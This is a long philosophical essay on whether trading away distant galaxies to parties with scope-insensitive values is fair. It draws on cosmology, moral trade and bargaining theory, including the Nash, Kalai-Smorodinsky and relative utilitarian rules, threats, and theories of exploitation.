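# Trading Away Distant Galaxies: Fair Exchange or Exploitation?

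## The proposed deal and the terms needed to judge it

Writers on the ethics of space and the long-term future have proposed dividing the universe between two groups with different values. One group would keep Earth, or perhaps the whole Milky Way, and live there as it sees fit. The other would take every other galaxy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The first group wants a good human world and would gain little from owning more galaxies. The second thinks that twice as much of a good thing is about twice as good, however much of it there already is. Each group would get nearly the best future it can imagine.

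Most people who have written about this arrangement like it, since neither side gives up much that it wants. But one side would get a single galaxy and the other billions, and a bargain can be unfair even when both parties are glad of it. Philosophers call it mutually beneficial exploitation when someone takes unfair advantage of another person in a deal that leaves that person better off than no deal would. Some accept the nonworseness claim, which is that a consensual deal that benefits both sides and harms no one else cannot be morally worse than no deal.

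### Four reasons for not wanting a galaxy

The group that stays near home supposedly does not care about the stars. At least four traits could make that true, and people discussing the deal tend to conflate them.

Bounded value is the easiest to write down. Let N be the number of galaxies within reach and r the number that one party controls. For a party that wants as much as it can get, a simple value function is

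L(r) = r / N

Here 0 means owning nothing, 1 means owning everything, and each galaxy adds the same amount. The function has no ceiling of its own (dividing by N only fixes the scale), so a universe ten times larger would hold ten times the value. Values like these are unbounded. They are also scope-sensitive, the term for values on which doubling the amount about doubles the good. A bounded alternative is

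B(r) = r / (r + s)

where s is the quantity that takes its holder halfway to the ideal. B climbs towards 1 and never passes it. Suppose that s is a hundredth of a galaxy and N is 20 billion. Someone with these bounded values and one galaxy stands at 0.99, and all the remaining galaxies together could add no more than the last 0.01. Someone with linear values who lacks only that one galaxy falls short of 1 by one part in 20 billion.

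B depends on a quantity that any galaxy could supply, and it doesn't refer to Earth. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of egoists who each want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup. Their values are bounded, but they have no particular reason to insist on the Milky Way. Attachment to a place is a different trait. Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay on dividing the cosmos, mentions believers who would not accept a simulated copy of Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, or an equivalent site elsewhere, as a substitute. Such attachment doesn't imply bounded values. Someone could want as many people as possible to live near the historical Earth, and could use a great deal of imported matter to support them.

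Discounting the future can also make people indifferent to distant galaxies. NGC 300 is the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, the group of galaxies bound by gravity to the Milky Way. It is about six million light years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), so reaching it would take at least six million years. If someone discounts future goods by only a thousandth of one percent a year, goods six million years away have less than one part in 10^26 of their original weight. That person may have linear values and no attachment to Earth, and would still trade away NGC 300 for almost nothing. They would give up Earth's own distant future just as readily, which many people attached to Earth would refuse to do. Nardo, who is one of them, rejects a division by time in which ordinary life gets the first million years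 and then hands everything over, because it would sacrifice later descendants and every sacred site.

The remaining term is "scope-insensitive", which describes values on which further amounts soon add little or nothing. Scope-insensitive values are often bounded too, but values can have either property without the other. The natural logarithm of r has no upper limit, yet going from one galaxy to 20 billion raises it by only about 24. The function B with s set at a trillion galaxies has an upper limit, but it is almost a straight line over the range that anyone could reach, so its holder would bargain for every galaxy like any linear maximiser. The deal requires a party whose curve flattens early, and it matters much less whether the curve also has an upper limit.

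One expression has room for all four traits:

U = f(Σ w·d^t·r)

The formula multiplies each amount r of a party's resources by a weight w for its location and a factor d^t for how late it becomes available, adds the results, and applies f to the total. A party could favor selling a remote galaxy because f levels off as the total grows, because w is large only near Earth, or because d is below 1. In the first case the seller must keep a modest quantity of resources, located anywhere. In the second it must keep Earth, and in the third it must keep resources that are available soon.

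Nardo groups the traits into two clusters. "Mundane" values are insensitive to scope, focused on the near future, concerned with physical atoms rather than computation, and limited to what ordinary causation can reach. "Exotic" values have the opposite features. The essay offers no survey data for this clustering, though the claim needs some. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill leave the question more open in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They list differences over location, time preference and risk as separate reasons why groups might trade.

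A person who cannot picture 20 billion galaxies may answer questions exactly as a person with scope-insensitive values would, though only the first is making a mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing their idealised preferences, meaning what each would want after gaining full information and reflecting well. Nardo tries to do this by introspection, and finds that imagining a universe ten times larger brings no joy to the part of the self that values weekend parties. But Nardo doubts this result, because people think about the size of the universe abstractly and about parties concretely.

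### How much lies within reach

The cosmic endowment is all the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Nearly all of it is far away, chiefly in other galaxies. The accelerating expansion of space sets its edge, because light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable part makes up about 4.5 percent of its volume.

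The usual count of about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10^21 stars, also comes from Ord. An older calculation in *A Map of the Universe* (2003) gives about 2 × 10^21 stars, which is consistent with this. The number of galaxies is less certain than the number of stars because it depends on how small an object can be and still count as a galaxy. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Nardo uses a total of two trillion. 4.5 percent of these totals is about 8 billion and 90 billion, respectively, so 20 billion is a reasonable round figure, accurate to within a factor of about five.

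All these numbers describe an upper limit, and they rest on assumptions that make them generous. Ord assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues, and he notes that the limits would need a new analysis if that model failed. He also assumes departure now and travel at the speed of light. Delay costs galaxies, since the affectable region shrinks all the time. Slower travel costs far more. At a constant speed v, the distance covered between a start time and an end time is

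R = ∫ (v / a(t)) dt

where a(t) is the scale of the universe relative to today, R is a distance on today's scale, and v is a fraction of the speed of light. Since v is constant it comes outside the integral, so half the speed reaches half the distance and an eighth of the volume. At half the speed of light, 20 billion galaxies become 2.5 billion. At a tenth, they become 20 million.

Other civilisations could also reduce the total. Nardo cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets expanding aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this might be too few even for mundane values, but that would be true only if those values need many galaxies. If one is enough, the Milky Way is only 0.001% of even the lowest total, so both sides can still get close to what they want.

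### From a nature reserve to a trade

The idea appeared in science fiction before it appeared in philosophy. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) traces it to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which biological humans keep Earth while disembodied minds run on hardware across the solar system. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the machines take the inner solar system and the humans have to move out.

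The best-known philosophical version comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a very powerful AI that acts on hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It would turn the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible, and everyone alive would probably die. Bostrom suggests that the AI could instead spare the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and still use a hundred billion other galaxies (a higher count than Ord's) to produce pleasure. He says this result is nearly as good in fractional terms, and that someone who prefers it can still place great weight on morality.

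The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denies this last point. The choice between the two universes affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. Sparing one galaxy might mean 10^24 flourishing beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. He suggests that excusing this loss by pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion people remain alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to the justification.

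On linear values, one galaxy is worth the same whether it is one of two or one of a hundred billion, so he is right if the decision-maker could have had everything. The objection is much weaker when the utilitarian needs somebody else's agreement, because a universe made entirely of hedonium is then no longer possible. In Bostrom's version, one decision-maker weighs two considerations, and there is no second party to trade with. Exploitation is possible only when the same division of galaxies results from a bargain.

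Tomasik had described such bargains the year before. He imagines factions competing for control of everything within reach, such as deep ecologists who want to keep wild ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in them. If each has an even chance of winning outright, each can expect 50 on a scale of 100. A compromise that removes the ecosystems the ecologists care least about might give each side 60. Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave. He regrets that more powerful factions will get more in any such settlement, but he accepts this as unavoidable.

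*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) sets out the general theory and defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares deeply about animals and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor, does not think that animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and that she will give one percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the trade. A moral trade is pure when both parties see the result as morally better, and mixed otherwise, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat. A galaxy deal would be pure if utilitarians made it with people who have a moral commitment to Earth, but mixed if they made it with Tomasik's egoists.

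Ord plots the possible agreements on a graph, with one axis for how good each party considers an option. He also marks the point where the two end up if they do not trade, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Each party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept. The surplus is the total gain from the trade, which the price divides between the parties.

If, borrowing Tomasik's even odds, each side has a 50 percent chance of getting all 20 billion galaxies without a deal and otherwise gets none, both sides expect 0.5 under the functions L and B from above. The bounded side would accept anything over a hundredth of a galaxy, since that amount already gives it 0.5 for certain. The linear side would give up anything short of 10 billion galaxies. Any deal between those two amounts leaves both sides better off. Giving the bounded side one galaxy is very close to the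 bottom of that range, yet it raises that side's value by its own measure from 0.5 to 0.99, which is 98 percent of the most it could gain. Much of the disagreement about the deal is over whether to judge it by the number of galaxies the bounded side gets, which is tiny, or by how well its values are satisfied, which is very well.

Ord claims only that a trade improves the world according to the people who make it, and it may worsen the world according to everyone else. Trade can also reward bad behaviour. A person who thinks animals worthless might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop, and a person with no interest in galaxies could likewise feign one. Ord also distinguishes two kinds of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his vegetarian diet, and that he would not have adopted it anyway. The second is hard to establish even between friends. In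 a galaxy deal, it means knowing whether the people who stay home would ever have settled the galaxies they are giving up.

### The case for the split, and who is left out

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have given the arrangement its fullest philosophical treatment. They ask what humanity should wish for if a genie could rearrange the reachable cosmos in any way physics allows. Their answer, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, is to preserve Earth and some surrounding region for humans and other Earth-life and to optimise the rest radically for some conception of moral value. This is a family of answers, because it leaves open where the boundary runs, what to optimise outside it, and what to do inside it.

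Baum and Owe mainly argue that the compromise takes very little away from optimisation. The Sun is one of at least 10^11 stars in the Milky Way, and people could keep the whole galaxy and still leave almost all of the universe for optimisation. They add that the split might prevent a war over the future of the cosmos, and that it is a hedge, because Earth would still have its value if the optimisation went wrong and filled space with something worthless. They also consider that the split might be the best outcome, not just a compromise, if preservation is worth more than optimisation on Earth and less everywhere else.

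A consistent optimiser will object that Earth should be optimised too, and Baum and Owe concede that they cannot definitively reject this. Others would have the preserved and the optimised live side by side, but Baum and Owe doubt that much of Earth would survive that. A more technical objection is that if the cosmos could contain infinite value, adding or subtracting a planet may not change the total.

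The most important objection to the deal's fairness comes from preservationists. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even in lifeless places and would leave the galaxies alone. Baum and Owe think that turning dead worlds into something better usually outweighs this. But a preservationist cares about every galaxy and wants them all untouched, so a deal that hands over all but one is close to a total defeat. It is therefore true of only some of the people who stay on Earth that they hardly care about the stars. Baum and Owe also acknowledge that the decision-makers cannot consult most of those the deal affects, so consent among the participants would make it just only up to a point. One of their variants divides outer space among different moralities, and another leaves reserves around inhabited or otherwise special places.

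Moorhouse and MacAskill present the split as a trade. In their example, most people hold common-sense views and turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, takes all the other accessible galaxies. The utilitarians could get those galaxies through trade even if they began as a small minority. They call two views resource-compatible when one stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both. Views that are easy to satisfy are often resource-compatible. Two linear views seldom are, because the best use of a galaxy under one is usually almost worthless under the other.

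The favourable arithmetic has limits. The Forethought paper points out that as people grow very rich, their spending shifts towards the wants with the most slowly diminishing returns, and these need not be noble. Someone might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. If most people were like this, few would be willing to sell. The paper also warns about threats, in which one party promises to make the world worse by another's values unless it gets concessions. Even so, it concludes that nearly satisfying the easily satisfied views would take a very small share of cosmic resources, and that humanity should aim to do it.

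Nardo turns the two-way split into a series of shells around Earth, a "stratified utopia". In the innermost shell, people go on driving, working ordinary jobs and holding parties, without extreme poverty or factory farming. The shells further out have very long lives, material abundance, redesigned bodies and then virtual worlds. The outermost shells hold minds built for maximal welfare, and finally matter that is arranged for idealised values and may contain no conscious beings. Nardo argues that markets, bargaining and even war would tend towards this pattern, since each side would devote the most resources to what it values most. However, Nardo gives the whole outcome only about a 5 percent chance.

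Nardo's case for the deal begins with a 99-to-1 split, in which mundane values are 99 percent satisfied with 1 percent of the cosmos and exotic values are 99 percent satisfied with the rest. Nardo adds that nobody in a good future should have to mourn what it destroyed. That standard is hard to meet even on Earth. In a discussion of the essay, Nardo concedes that some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make way for it. Distant galaxies would not resolve that conflict, because both groups care about the same site.

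Nardo's plan includes "firewalls" to keep information about the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. People born in the inner shells would not know what their ancestors had given away. Nardo sees an injustice here, because by most standards their lives would go worse than lives further out. He proposes to move them outward when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection.

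Nardo also lists a plainer worry, that taking almost all the stars and calling it a fair division is not nice. Nardo answers in the essay that a "stellar theory of value", which measures a share by counting stars, would probably do no better than older theories that measured value in gold or labour. In a short forum note, which drew some angry replies, Nardo is less sure, and asks whether it would be "nice" for scope-sensitive people to acquire all the stars from people who hardly care about them. The word comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses it, roughly, for leaving room for those who want something different even when one could override them. Nardo's first reaction is that acquiring all the stars would be selfish and a grab for power. The second is that it would be presumptuous to assume other people want galaxies when they don't.

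## What bargaining theory says about a fair split

The two sides' reservation prices can be so far apart that many galaxy deals would leave both better off than no deal. Bargaining theorists use game theory to try to single out one of these deals. They work with utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. This makes their answers precise, but utilities don't measure how many galaxies each side gets, and the complaint about the deal is that one side gets so few.

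### Two rules for choosing a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could cooperate in several ways and must settle on one. He assumes that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes completely, and that neither can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent. He sets out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, and proves that only one rule meets them all.

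There are four conditions. Under Pareto optimality, the parties never settle on one agreement when another would be better for both. Under symmetry, parties in identical positions gain equally. Scale invariance means that multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference, since utility has no natural unit or zero. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that removing options the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice unchanged. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. Nash's rule is to choose the agreement that both prefer to no deal and that has the largest value of

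(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill got the better of Jack, because multiplying Jack's utilities by 2.4 would make the gains equal, and Nash's rule would still pick the same trade. If they could also pay each other money, and each valued money roughly linearly, the rule would give them equal money profits.

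Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of conditions. They drop independence and add a condition about new opportunities: if more agreements become possible while each party's best possible result stays the same, neither party should end up worse off. Let m₁ and m₂ be the best results that each party could get from a deal the other would accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the best agreement for which

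(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

Each party then gets the same percentage of the most it could have gained.

### Dividing a single stock of resources

Suppose a bounded party and a linear party are dividing one stock of resources, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The bounded party's share is s, the linear party's utility is 1 − s, and the bounded party's utility is 1 − e^(−100s). One percent of the resources takes the bounded party 63 percent of the way to its ideal, and five percent takes it more than 99 percent of the way.

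To apply Nash's rule, multiply the two utilities and set the derivative to zero, which gives

e^(100s) = 101 − 100s

The solution is s ≈ 0.046, so the bounded party gets 4.6 percent of the resources and 99 percent of its maximum utility. Both parties have a maximum utility of 1 (almost exactly 1 for the bounded party), so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes their utilities equal. The bounded party then gets s = e^(−100s), or about 3.4 percent of the resources, and each party reaches about 97 percent of its maximum.

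The difference between the rules is easier to see if some technical obstacle prevents the linear party from using more than 98 percent of the stock. Nash's rule still gives the bounded party 4.6 percent, because the obstacle removes only options that the rule would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises the bounded party's share from 3.4 to 3.9 percent, because it gives both parties the same percentage of their best possible results, and the linear party's best possible result is now lower.

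The number 100 in the bounded party's utility function determines how early its curve flattens. Other values give these results:

| Number in the exponent | Share under Nash | Satisfaction | Share under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8% | 89% | 17.5% | 83% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 99% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 99.9% | 0.52% | 99.5% |

Knowing how easily someone is satisfied is still not enough to work out their share. Suppose two people would each be 99 percent satisfied with one galaxy out of 20 billion. The first has the utility function r/(r + 0.01), where r is the number of galaxies, and the second has 1 − e^(−4.6r). If each bargains with someone whose utility is linear in galaxies, and nobody gets anything if the talks fail, Nash's rule gives the first person about 14,000 galaxies and the second between five and six. The two differ only in how quickly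 further galaxies remove the last one percent of dissatisfaction, which a survey probably could not detect.

### Why the easily satisfied party gets so little

These numbers illustrate a general result that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. Under either rule, a more risk-averse bargainer does worse against the same opponent. Risk aversion matters here because these utilities also describe choices between gambles. The bounded party in the main example would rather have 0.7 percent of the resources for certain than toss a coin for all of them, while the linear party would want half to give up the toss.

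If bargaining started from equal halves, the linear party would, for one more percentage point of the resources, accept about a 2 percent chance that the talks collapse. The bounded party already has nearly everything it can use, so it would accept practically no risk for the same gain. The linear party can therefore keep pushing for more until the bounded party's share falls to 4.6 percent, where both would accept the same small risk for a small further gain.

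The bounded party's small share may still be fair. If the parties moved from Nash's split to equal halves, the linear party would lose 45 percent of its ideal and the bounded party would get only 1 percent closer to its own, so someone who wanted to be fair to both might well keep Nash's split. The bounded party would also have little reason to lie about its values, since pretending to be linear would get it half the resources but only 1 percent more utility.

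But the bounded party is indifferent to more resources only once it has a few percent of them. When it has nothing, a little more is worth a hundred times as much to it as to the linear party, measured as a fraction of each one's ideal. In this example it will have nothing if the talks fail, so it bargains as someone in need. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) gives some support to this reading. It shows that under Nash's rule, risk aversion weakens a bargainer only when it applies to gambles with bad outcomes. It also shows that for any bargainer, there is another who is more risk-averse about everything except the very worst outcomes and yet gets better terms against every opponent. The low price thus comes partly from contentment with a little and partly from fear of getting nothing, and theories of exploitation that define a fair price may treat these two causes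 differently.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise another doubt about the 1981 result. When two risk-averse people bargain over a dollar, Nash's rule gives them a definite split with no lottery in it, so it is unclear why their attitudes to lotteries should matter. Volij and Winter rework the problem using Yaari's theory of choice, which separates how much people value money from how they feel about risk. Under that theory, if both bargainers are risk-averse, making one of them more so does not change the split. This matters for galaxies because a standard utility function can make someone who could put every galaxy to good use, but dreads ending up with none, look just like someone who doesn't care about the stars.

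Risk aversion can also be an advantage. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, look at agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms it needs before it will sign. This would apply to a galaxy deal if the people staying home feared that the buyers, once they controlled nearly everything, would return to take Earth. Osborne finds a similar reversal in a strategic model where the bargainers have incomplete information. One person's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and people may want to appear more risk-averse than they are. So cautious people don't always get poor terms, although they do in the simple split above.

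### Trading one region for another

With only one kind of resource, the parties have nothing to trade. If each already owned half of the stock securely, any transfer that helped one would hurt the other. The bounded party would keep its 50 percent, even though the same preferences got it 4.6 percent when it started with nothing. For a sale to make sense, the linear party must own something that the bounded party wants more than distant galaxies, such as part of the region around Earth.

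Nardo's essay has a small example with two such goods. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the side with exotic values, and y its share of distant resources. The two utilities are

Earth-loving side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Exotic side: x + 100y

The Earth-loving side values the nearby region a hundred times as much as the distant one, and the exotic side has the opposite preference. Each side starts with half of each region, which gives it a utility of 50.5. If the Earth-loving side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each reaches 100, a gain of 49.5. This division is the solution under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules.

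The Earth-loving side would also agree to something much worse. Its half of the distant resources is worth only 0.5 to it, the same as 0.005 of the nearby resources, so 0.005 is its reservation price. If the exotic side offers slightly more, 0.006 of the nearby resources, the Earth-loving side accepts and gains 0.1, while the exotic side gains 49.994. No further trade can then benefit both sides, because the Earth-loving side has no distant resources left to offer for the remaining nearby ones. The deal is consensual, mutually beneficial and Pareto optimal, yet one side gains about 500 times as much as the other on Nardo's scale. Requiring that both sides gain therefore puts almost no limit on how they divide the surplus. The total surplus is also only about half of what it could have been, because the exotic side keeps nearby resources that it barely values.

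Nash's rule would not allow such a price, but its result depends little on what each side owned at the start. If the Earth-loving side begins with the same fraction of both regions, and that fraction is anywhere between 2 and 98 percent, Nash's rule gives it the whole nearby region and nothing else. It would therefore get the same share whether it started with one tenth of the universe or nine tenths. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the split starts to change at less extreme starting shares. If the Earth-loving side starts with 10 percent of both regions, the exotic side gets about 7 percent of the nearby region. Both rules take the starting shares as given, whether or not they were just.

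The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that people who bargained now might get most of what they want just by securing goods whose value soon levels off. Once they were very rich, they would have only their linear wants left to bargain over.

### A rule that can favour the easily satisfied

Another approach adds the gains instead of multiplying them. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, the rule first rescales each party's utility so that having no deal counts as 0 and the party's best possible result counts as 1. It then picks the agreement with the largest total. Peitler (2023) defends a rule of this kind, the relative utilitarian solution, in *Rational Bargaining*. He argues that bargaining outcomes should be interpretable as the choices of a rational agent, and that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both fail this test.

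In the single-stock example, where both parties start with nothing, adding the rescaled gains gives the bounded party 4.6 percent, almost exactly what Nash's rule gives it. The result can be very different when the parties already own something. In an example from an online forum, Alice and Bob each start with one unit of a resource. Alice's utility equals the amount she has. Bob's does too, up to one unit, but further resources add only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units adds nothing. Bob can gain at most 0.1 and Alice at most 1, so the rescaling multiplies his utility by ten and leaves hers unchanged. Between 1 and 1.9 units, extra resources then add slightly more to Bob's rescaled utility than to Alice's. The rule gives Bob 1.9 of the two units because his possible gain was so small.

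Alice drops from 1 unit to 0.1 and would never agree to this. One can repair the rule by excluding any result that is worse for someone than no deal, and Alice then keeps her unit. Even so, the example shows that diminishing returns do not always weaken a party's position in a bargain. The unrepaired rule can also give odd results for two linear parties. If Alice owns slightly more than Carol, another linear party, then Alice has slightly less left to gain, so the rescaling magnifies her utility more and she gets everything.

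### Threats

In Nash's 1950 model, neither side can affect the other without the other's consent, so threats are impossible. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to include threats, which work by changing the disagreement point.

Suppose that, in the single-stock example, the linear party can respond to failed talks by inflicting an outcome as bad for the bounded party as its ideal is good, a utility of −1 instead of 0. Nash's rule then gives the bounded party 3.9 percent of the resources instead of 4.6. If the threat is ten times as bad, the share falls to 2.2 percent, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the bounded party gets nothing. These figures exaggerate the danger because they assume that the linear party would certainly carry out the threat and would lose nothing by doing so. But they show how vulnerable a party is to threats when its utility has an upper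 limit but no lower limit. Forethought likewise warns that, on views like that party's, using even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

Unequal strength alone has a milder effect. Suppose the parties will fight a war for the whole stock if they fail to agree. If the linear party has a 90 percent chance of winning, Nash's rule gives the bounded party 2.3 percent. If the bounded party has a 90 percent chance of winning, it gets 6.7 percent.

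Threats also make mutual benefit a weaker test of fairness. In Nardo's example, the Earth-loving side would normally reject a deal that left it with less than 50.5 percent of the nearby region and nothing else. But if the exotic side threatened to wreck the Earth-loving side's half of that region, the Earth-loving side would be better off accepting just over half a percent than having no deal. Such a deal would be extortion even though both sides would gain compared with the threatened outcome.

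### Sellers who care what happens out there

The analysis so far assumes that each side cares only about what it owns. Real sellers might also care a great deal about what the buyers do. Someone with sole control of a galaxy could fill it with simulated torture, and most people would find that unacceptable however far away it was.

Suppose that in Nardo's example the Earth-loving side loses c units of utility if the exotic side uses all the distant resources, and proportionally less if it uses only some. Selling half of those resources then lowers the Earth-loving side's utility by 0.5(1 + c), so its reservation price rises to 0.005(1 + c) of the nearby region. When c reaches 99, the price is half of the nearby region, which is all the exotic side has to offer, so no deal is possible if c is any higher. The environmentalists who want every galaxy left alone have a high c, and no amount of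 land near home may be enough for them.

Buyers can give up less in exchange for a galaxy if they accept conditions on its use. For example, they might accept inspections that prove the galaxy contains little suffering and reveal nothing else about it. Sellers would then need less compensation than they would for tolerating complete secrecy. But an owner who controls the inspections can falsify the results, and a rival who controls them can use false accusations as a pretext for attack.

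The number c can also be negative. If the sellers like what the buyers would build exactly as much as they like owning the resources themselves, c is −1 and they would give their half away.

### Two parties who both want everything

Two parties gain much less from trade when both are linear and want different things. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree over which deity. Because no single act can worship both deities, they may have less to gain from trading with each other than either has from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

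Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) offers a partial answer. If two linear parties make a hybrid of their favourite goods, each can at most double the value it gets, even when the hybrid is nearly perfect by both standards. The gains can be much larger when many people all value the same good a little. Suppose that a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, but also values a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations, a thousandth as much. Acting alone, everyone makes copies of themselves. If they all agree to make the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as valuable to them, and is a thousand times better off.

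Switching from a private good to a shared one is worthwhile when the number of participants, multiplied by the shared good's value relative to the private good, is more than one. With only two parties, both would have to value the shared good more than half as much as their private projects. The paper also gives an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people, who also want basic goods. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic goods, $96 trillion on copies of themselves and nothing on the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on basic goods and $99 trillion on the shared good.

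Coordination is difficult because everyone would prefer that the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if every person signs can fail if one eccentric refuses, and a contract that needs only 90 percent tempts people to leave the signing to others. Some might alter their values to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought therefore leans towards taxation by governments. The argument also fails for people who spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, which is roughly how people give to charity now. A coalition could also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

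The bounded sellers would also lose less by giving up ownership if the linear buyers used the galaxies for something the sellers valued too. But the sellers would be relying on the buyers' plans, and the paper predicts that people with diminishing returns will trade away most of what they have. One reason it gives is that these people would be less willing to exchange safe resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens might already occupy.

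### Why utilities cannot settle shares of galaxies

An example from Volij and Winter shows what scale invariance leaves out. Two people bargain over 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to whoever gets it. Then the second person's payment rises to two cents per chip. In the example, both people value money linearly, so this doubles the second person's utilities, and any scale-invariant rule divides the chips as before. If they split the chips equally, the first person now gets 25 cents and the second gets 50. This may be fair because they have equal numbers of chips, or unfair because they have unequal amounts of money. A scale-invariant rule can't settle the question, because it treats a real change in what people receive like a change of units.

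Most work on bargaining rules such as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky starts from the set of possible utilities and leaves out the goods themselves, as de Clippel (2009) observes in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*. Two disputes with the same utilities therefore get the same solution under a given rule, even if one is about sandwiches and the other about most of the galaxies in the universe.

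A version of Nash's rule can give one party more bargaining power by applying an exponent to each party's gain before multiplying the gains. This could in principle produce any division of the single stock. But for the bounded party to get half of the resources, its exponent would have to be about 10^20 times the linear party's, which is far too large to count as a small correction for fairness. Anyone who thinks that people have equal claims to the cosmos has to argue for that separately and impose it on the bargain, for example through the starting shares. The view that only satisfaction matters also requires a separate argument, as well as a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

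### Bargains inside one person

Ignoring scale looks like a clear advantage in one setting, when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) suggests treating the theories as traders. Each theory gets an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If no contract would benefit them all, each spends their own share. That outcome is also the disagreement point when they do bargain, and the Nash solution selects the contract.

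In one of their cases, Jane wants to give away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which tells her to fund contraception. If she splits the money, the two projects cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets. With f, c and m as the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the authors score the options as

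Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception gives each theory 0. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, which gives each theory 3.

Multiplying either theory's scores by ten or a trillion does not change the bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this in favour of their approach. Jane does not need to know how a utilitarian's units compare with those of someone who believes in absolute moral rules, and a theory she thinks very unlikely cannot determine her decisions just because it assigns enormous stakes. By contrast, maximising expected value across theories would require a common scale, and a tiny credence in eternal damnation could dominate the calculation.

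Someone torn between ordinary human life and the greatest possible total wellbeing could divide the cosmos this way, much as Nardo does with two sets of his own values. If the representative of ordinary life got a poor bargain, nobody would have taken advantage of anyone, because the representatives are imaginary and the person reasoning owns all the resources. But if two groups of people divided the cosmos the same way, one of them could have a real complaint.

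## Theories of exploitation when both sides gain

Philosophers who study exploitation often begin with a rescue. In an example from Vrousalis's (2017) survey of the field, *Exploitation*, a passer-by finds a woman trapped in a pit and could easily get her out. He offers to help only if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract, and she signs. Both gain. Vrousalis thinks that if this is not exploitation, nothing is, and even his critics tend to agree about the case. But they disagree about what the rescuer did wrong, and their explanations lead to different verdicts on the galaxy deal.

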